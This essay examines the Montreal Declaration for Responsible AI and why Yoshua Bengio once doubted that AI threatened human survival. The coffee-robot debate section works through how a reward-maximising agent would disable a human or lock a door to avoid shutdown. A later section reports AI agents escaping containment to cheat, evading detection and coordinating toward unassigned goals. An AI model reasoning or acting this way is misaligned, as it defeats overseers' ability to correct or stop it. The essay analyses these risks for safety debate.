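Clause 8.2 does not forbid the laboratory from withholding the first model. The general prudence principle requires developers to anticipate adverse consequences "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures. This duty has no probability threshold. But clause 5.10 favours openness, and neither principle outranks the other, so the laboratory could cite the Declaration to support either withholding the model or releasing it.

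The Montreal Declaration contains a better test in clause 5.5, which requires public authorities to publish the code of their decision-making algorithms, except for those that present "a high risk of serious danger if misused". That exception depends on what would happen after misuse, regardless of how likely misuse is, and the first model would qualify. But the exception covers only code that public authorities use to make decisions.

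Clause 8.1 of the Montreal Declaration calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of AI research. Bengio had therefore helped write a text that addressed dual use, though he later criticized himself for ignoring the issue.

### Silence on superintelligence

The Montréal Declaration does not mention superintelligence, human-level AI or loss of control in its preamble, principles or glossary. The "first danger" in the preamble is the illusion "that we can master the future through calculations", a warning about officials who trust numbers too much. The glossary explains reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to maximise a reward, but mentions no danger in it. The recommendations accompanying the principles covered algorithmic governance, digital literacy, inclusion and ecological sustainability.

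This omission was normal at the time. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff compared a number of AI ethics guidelines and found no discussion of existential threats in any of them. The omission is therefore weak evidence about Bengio's own views, but it does show that he could promote a broad statement on the dangers of AI that left out the one he would later stress most.

### Signatures, tools and comparisons

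The Montréal Declaration's list of signatories, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, includes 306 organisations, up from 277 in an earlier copy. Among them are Canada's National Research Council, Quebec's privacy regulator, a large Montreal hospital and the Quebec Liberal Party. The list also includes the Munich embassy of Užupis, a self-declared republic in a district of Vilnius, and one company appears twice under slightly different spellings. Signing evidently required little, so the number of signatories is poor evidence that they changed their behaviour.

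Bretel (2023), in *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, tried to find out what signatories had done. Bretel, a doctoral student working at Mila whose supervisors included Dilhac, contacted nearly 150 organisations and obtained about ten interviews. Some interviewees had signed after experiences such as harassment or identity theft. Many signatories had little to do with computing and treated the text as a general charter of ethics. At one firm, the engineers delegated responsibility to an ethicist who followed each project from design to market. Bretel concluded that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal problems in their own situations. Those who answered were probably more committed than those who did not, so this finding may overstate signatories' progress.

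Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) turned the Declaration's principles into a practical guide for people who develop or use AI systems, *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*. They wrote it for Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI. The Montréal Declaration (2022) project also published an activity report for 2018 to 2022, which lists outreach and implementation work that drew on the principles and sets priorities. The project compiled the report in consultation with the Declaration's authors, partners and signatories, so it is a record of activity by supporters, not an independent evaluation.

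Raso, a law professor at McGill University, writes in *Responsible AI* (2024) that Quebec's Chief Scientist promoted the Declaration and relied on it. But the federal law on AI was still a bill when that article came out. Six years after the Declaration's launch, its influence on discussion was much clearer than its influence on legislation.

The Montreal Declaration is well established in the academic literature. Anna Jobin and colleagues included it in a worldwide survey of guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Hagendorff found it was the only text in his comparison to address democratic control and political deliberation, which supports its organisers' claim that they treated AI as a public question. In *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alexandra Luccioni and Bengio called it one of the two "most relevant and extensive initiatives" of its kind, though Bengio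 had worked on the Declaration himself.

### The critics and the replies

Raso's main complaint is that the Declaration and similar documents lack "teeth". Engineers and lawyers also have broadly worded codes, but licensing bodies investigate complaints against members of these professions and impose penalties. Dilhac had told the committee that the Declaration was meant to guide laws and industrial standards, and that the Helsinki Declaration on medical research was not binding either. The comparison is fair but limited. The Helsinki principles gained force because ethics committees and medical journals insisted on them, and the Montreal principles have no comparable enforcers.

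Raso reports that Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, found many of the clauses so general that they do not concern AI specifically. They also objected that the declaration's writers never asked whether some technologies should exist. The first criticism is true of clause 1.1, on improving living conditions, but not of clause 5.9, under which users of a chatbot should easily be able to tell that it is a machine. Dilhac answered that each sector needs its own standards, since privacy rules for banks will differ from those for hospitals. The second criticism is harder to answer, because although clause 2.2 forbids "oppressive surveillance", no clause names a product, such as police face recognition, that companies should stop selling.

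Raso also thought the project too close to the AI industry, and argued that such initiatives redefine responsibility in ways that sustain the industry's business model. Dilhac had told the committee that companies "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles" in place of citizens and experts. Yet one of the 18 writers, Joëlle Pineau, directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal while teaching at McGill, and Bengio had co-founded Element AI. Two people with such ties could not have dictated the text, and its clauses against monopolies and covert profiling were hardly in Facebook's interest. The choice of disciplines may have mattered more, as Raso noted that the team had no specialists in race, disability or media studies. Raso added that the public record does not show who attended the workshops or how freely they could dissent.

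Raso also objected that setting the scenarios in 2025 made harm seem hypothetical when software was already harming people, for instance by wrongly denying them benefits. Dilhac defended looking ahead, arguing that society had to act before the digital infrastructure was complete. Both have a point, but the consultation could easily have used real cases alongside invented ones.

Philosophers commonly use the phrase "all sentient beings" to include animals, so Raso is least convincing when connecting it with longtermism, a movement that gives great moral weight to the far future, and even with eugenics. Clause 6.1 forbids discrimination on ethnic and sexual grounds, among others, but Raso reads clause 6.2 as tolerating hierarchies of race and gender because that clause names only power, wealth and knowledge.

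### The Declaration in 2025 and 2026

The workshop scenarios were set in a year that has now passed, and the Declaration survives mostly as a reference text. It is available in ten languages. The latest news item on the project's home page, *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023), announced a grant of $13,276 on 14 December 2023. Researchers still cite the Declaration. *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), a survey, includes it among current frameworks, and *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists it in the bibliography, crediting all 18 writers.

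The writers called the Declaration "an open guidance document", to be revised as knowledge and technology changed. In late 2023 Bretel saw no need to update its concepts, even for AI that generates text and images, though some recommendations might have to change. That seems right for privacy, discrimination and human responsibility, but clause 8.2 needs rewriting because a laboratory that followed it literally could publish a model with a small chance of causing an enormous disaster.

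## Why did Bengio doubt that AI threatened human survival?

The Declaration doesn't discuss superintelligence, which matches what Bengio was telling interviewers at the time. He thought that human-level AI was far away and that the systems he knew how to build could not escape human control. But he never called an AI catastrophe impossible, and in 2017 he accepted funding to work on preventing one.

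### What he said from 2016 to mid-2019

In January 2016 Knight asked Bengio whether an AI could start improving itself and become hard to control. "It's not how AI is built these days," Bengio replied. He said that machines learned slowly from millions of examples and improved only "in very specialized ways". This accurately described the AI of 2016 but did not address later AI. In an online discussion of the interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a reader similarly complained that Bengio had addressed imminent extinction but not extinction that might come later. In the same discussion, a doctoral student from Bengio's laboratory reported several conversations with him on the subject and wrote that he "has moved on this issue".

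A year later Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, in California. He told Conn that the discussions of safe AI "left a strong impression on me", and agreed that he had thought less about the subject before. He was particularly impressed by the technical proposals of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

He signed the conference's principles but thought the word "assured" was too strong in the one on value alignment, which called for highly autonomous systems whose goals "can be assured to align with human values". Much of what people value is innate, he said, so machines may be unable to learn it from data, and philosophers may have trouble finding it by introspection. He would have preferred a promise to do one's best. His objection could have been a reason to worry, since a very powerful machine is dangerous if nobody can assure its alignment. Bengio did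 not draw that conclusion, presumably because he thought no such machine was near.

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, announced $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research in Montreal. According to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), $1.6 million was for Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and the rest was for two professors at McGill. Bengio had said he could use $400,000 a year productively, and the foundation gave him that amount. Some of its advisers had reservations about his research plan, but it left him free to change the plan. It also chose to fund him because many talented researchers passed through his laboratory.

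Open Philanthropy reported "significant overlap" between Bengio's perspective on AI safety and its own. A funder has reason to stress agreement when it justifies a grant, but the statement is still good evidence that he did not dismiss the subject.

His public statements nevertheless became blunter. When Ford asked him in 2018 about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, Bengio said, "I'm not concerned about these things." He called such scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned", but allowed that things might be different in a few decades.

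That October, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called existential risk very unlikely but worth academic study, like the possibility of a meteorite destroying the Earth. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended. Astronomers search for dangerous asteroids because the loss would be enormous, even though an impact in any given year is very unlikely. Their work also doesn't make an impact more likely, whereas AI researchers were trying to build the technology that could pose the risk.

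Bengio also complained to Fridman about *Ex Machina*, a film in which a lone genius builds a humanlike robot in a secluded house. He said that real science advances in small steps through the work of a large community, and that information leaks even from company laboratories. This is a good argument that a secret breakthrough is unlikely, but a field can advance in the open and still surprise its own members, which is roughly what happened in 2022.

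In June 2019, Bengio told Takahashi that human-level AI might take ten years or 100. He compared research to climbing a mountain, where the obstacles in view might be the last ones or might hide ten more. If he really could not tell, he had no good grounds for thinking there was plenty of time.

### The coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun posted on Facebook an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed.

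Russell replied with an imaginary robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said that the robot, even without any hatred or survival instinct, would press the button no matter how small the chance of being switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to stay switched on and gain power.

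Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it disables the human. A robot that maximizes only its expected score will disable the human to gain the extra 0.01.

Bengio asked LeCun to respond. LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a superintelligent machine without safeguards in its objective, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. In the example, the safeguard would be a penalty for disabling the human. With a penalty of 0.02, pressing the button yields only 0.98, so the robot does better by leaving the human alone. Any penalty above 0.01 has this effect.

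But the necessary penalty depends on how much the robot could lose. If it expects to fetch 10,000 coffees and faces a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at the start, its expected loss is 100 coffees, and the penalty must exceed 100. A penalty for disabling the human also would not stop the robot from locking the kitchen door to keep the human away from the switch. If designers penalise 99 out of 100 harmful methods, a good enough optimiser will find the last one. Richard Mallah, defending Russell, said there were "too many caveats" to add each one to an objective. Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine.

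Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If an attack has a 5% chance of failure, the coffee robot's expected score falls to 0.95, and it should leave the human alone. This argument works for a weak robot, but once the robot can bring the chance of failure below 1%, attacking gives it the higher expected score again. Zador's argument is therefore least reassuring about the most capable machines.

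LeCun's better reply was that people can correct an objective when it goes wrong. Societies use laws to correct companies' objectives, and he thought correcting machines would be easier because engineers can modify them directly. Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun's remedy works if people notice the mistake in time and the machine doesn't stop them from fixing it, but the coffee robot's objective gives it a reason to resist correction.

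LeCun also pointed out that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that could invent strategies in the real world. Until somebody did, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

### Between LeCun and Russell

Bengio summarised both sides and said that the dispute came down to whether people could solve value alignment. He was not sure they could, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were perhaps satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success and Russell was not. With nearly eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to almost eight million expected deaths, so someone could accept LeCun's odds and still want the precautions that Russell wanted.

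Bengio leaned towards Russell on the technical questions. LeCun had proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as one network evaluates another's output in some image generators. Bengio replied that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed evaluator ends up producing the same thing repeatedly.

Bengio preferred Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about the effects of its actions and avoids those that might hurt people. Suppose the coffee robot thinks there is a 1% chance that locking the door would do harm equal to ten lost coffees. The expected harm is 0.1 coffees, ten times what it would gain. Because of its uncertainty, the robot would leave the door unlocked without a designer having to list a penalty for locking it, as long as it estimates the chance and the harm sensibly.

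Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have more control over machines than over other people, and that the Terminator stories in the media were misleading. But right after his summary, he had also raised a worry that neither side had discussed much, asking "how can we guarantee that no single human will act stupidly", or greedily, and release dangerous AI. LeCun and Russell were mostly arguing about what a sensible designer could achieve, but a reckless one may not build in safeguards. Bengio later added that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems gain power, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

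Bengio read Russell's *Human Compatible* in draft around this time. He recalls in his August 2023 essay that he understood the argument intellectually, but that it did not shake his belief that AI research was good for society.

The evidence for 2020 to 2022 is indirect. About six years after the first comment, the student from the 2016 discussion wrote that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, had changed the views of researchers in general "somewhat". Bengio was working on a new way to train large networks that might help them reason, so he was trying to bring human-level AI closer.

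### "Decades to centuries away"

Bengio gives most of the reasons for his old doubts in the essay. The most important was that he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In August 2023 he changed that estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, which meant between 2028 and 2043. He had first looked for ChatGPT's failures, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned even better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data.

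This contradicted what he had said five years earlier. He had told Fridman that going from 100 layers to 10,000 would not solve the problem, and that researchers needed "fairly drastic changes" in how machines learn. He accepted that networks would need more computing power to gain broad knowledge, so his mistake was about how much added size could achieve. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio still agrees that AI is missing fundamental pieces, but he stresses the enormous sums companies are spending. Developers have since made models larger and also trained them to reason step by step, so he may have been partly right about the missing pieces.

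As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Human-level AI now looks very unlikely to be centuries away. It is too early to judge Bengio's new range, since it begins in 2028.

Bengio's old forecast was wrong, but most of his field made the same mistake. His reasoning was also faulty, because he treated not knowing the date as if it meant the date was far off.

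### Why current methods seemed safe

Bengio told Ford that the frightening scenarios were incompatible with how researchers built AI. That was reasonable when a typical AI program labelled photographs, but the argument depended on how people used deep learning. In the essay, Bengio cites AutoGPT, a 2023 program that made it easy to turn a chatbot into an agent that could pursue goals on the internet.

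In 2016 Bengio found it reassuring that machines learned slowly from examples. In a later interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, the same process alarmed him because no programmer decides how the system will behave. He said that you give it experience "and then you get what you get".

In September 2026, Bengio discussed real cases in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, which describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he calls recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview" of losing control. He was starker in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). These incidents refute the claim that systems built with current methods cannot get out of control. They are much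 weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because breaking out of a test environment is far easier than defeating every human effort to regain control.

In 2016 Bengio told Knight that machines improved themselves "very, very slowly", but that description is also out of date. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still direct this work, and no program is known to have rewritten itself into a superintelligence, but AI systems are helping to build their successors.

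### Could safety research wait?

According to the essay, Bengio and others imagined that human-level AI would be very different from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. This forecast was largely wrong because the systems that changed his mind were still large neural networks.

Bengio's reasoning would have been weak even if his forecast had been right. A new kind of machine is more dangerous if nobody can prepare for it. Russell had also answered the point in the 2019 debate. He argued that a future system could do harm by pursuing a fixed objective more effectively, and that people can see this without knowing how the system will pursue it. Bengio had also taken a four-year grant for such research, so he cannot have thought it useless.

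In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. He was developing it at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025. His plan, which he calls Scientist AI, is to build systems that explain and predict without having goals of their own. Critics cited by 80,000 Hours (2026) reply that the leading systems are advancing so fast that his may arrive too late to matter. If they are right, starting this work earlier would have been valuable.

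### Benefits first, nearer harms first

Bengio expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. Useful systems did come first, but this does not make the later danger smaller. Profitable products also attract investment, which brings more powerful systems sooner. In the essay, Bengio accepts that the benefits are "not sufficient to compensate" for possible disasters on the scale of nuclear war.

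He also thought that killer robots, discrimination and other near-term harms deserved the attention that superintelligence was getting. This was a sensible priority for someone who believed human-level AI was generations away. He was less convincing when he told Ford that fears of superintelligence were perhaps drawing attention away from urgent problems. He guessed in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, that about 0.1% of people in machine learning used to pay attention to existential risk. If that is roughly right, the subject took almost no attention away from other research, though it did take up space in newspapers. He now thinks many of the same rules would help with both kinds of harm.

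The essay includes a story that distinguishes Bengio's forecasting errors from his reasoning errors. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Before 2023, Bengio took Fermi's approach. He could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT, but he could have asked in 2019 what researchers should do if the ten-year possibility came true. He also notes that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction, which is what he had called superintelligence in 2018.

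### Looking the other way

Since 2023, Bengio has attributed his earlier doubts partly to psychology. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that it is more comfortable to believe your work is good for humanity than to think it could be destructive. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

He still gave this explanation in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. According to a summary by Podcasts Distilled, he regrets not seeing the risks earlier and says he unconsciously pushed his concerns away until ChatGPT appeared and he thought about his grandson's future. The summary wrongly dates ChatGPT's release to early 2023, so it can't be relied on for his exact words. The Singju Post's introduction to a February 2026 interview describes his move from deep anxiety to a more optimistic search for systems that are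 "safe by design". A November CBS News headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, suggests that his optimism has limits.

There is some evidence that Bengio avoided the subject. He told Obsolete that David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, was very concerned about existential risk, but that he "didn't really pay too much attention". His change of mind does not need a psychological explanation, however. Russell had persuaded him that alignment was difficult, and after ChatGPT he came to believe that time was short, which he summed up as "one plus one equals two".

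His memories of the old forecast also vary. He gave "decades to centuries" in the essay and about 50 years on The New Yorker Radio Hour, and he agreed when Obsolete suggested 20 to 100 years. These are all long timelines, but he is not known to have published any of them at the time.

Bengio may have judged his earlier views too harshly in hindsight. He told Obsolete that ten years earlier, or maybe even five, he might have dismissed the danger of machines smarter than people by saying "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Yet in January 2017 he had objected to the word "assured" because he doubted that anyone could completely guarantee that machines would do what people want.
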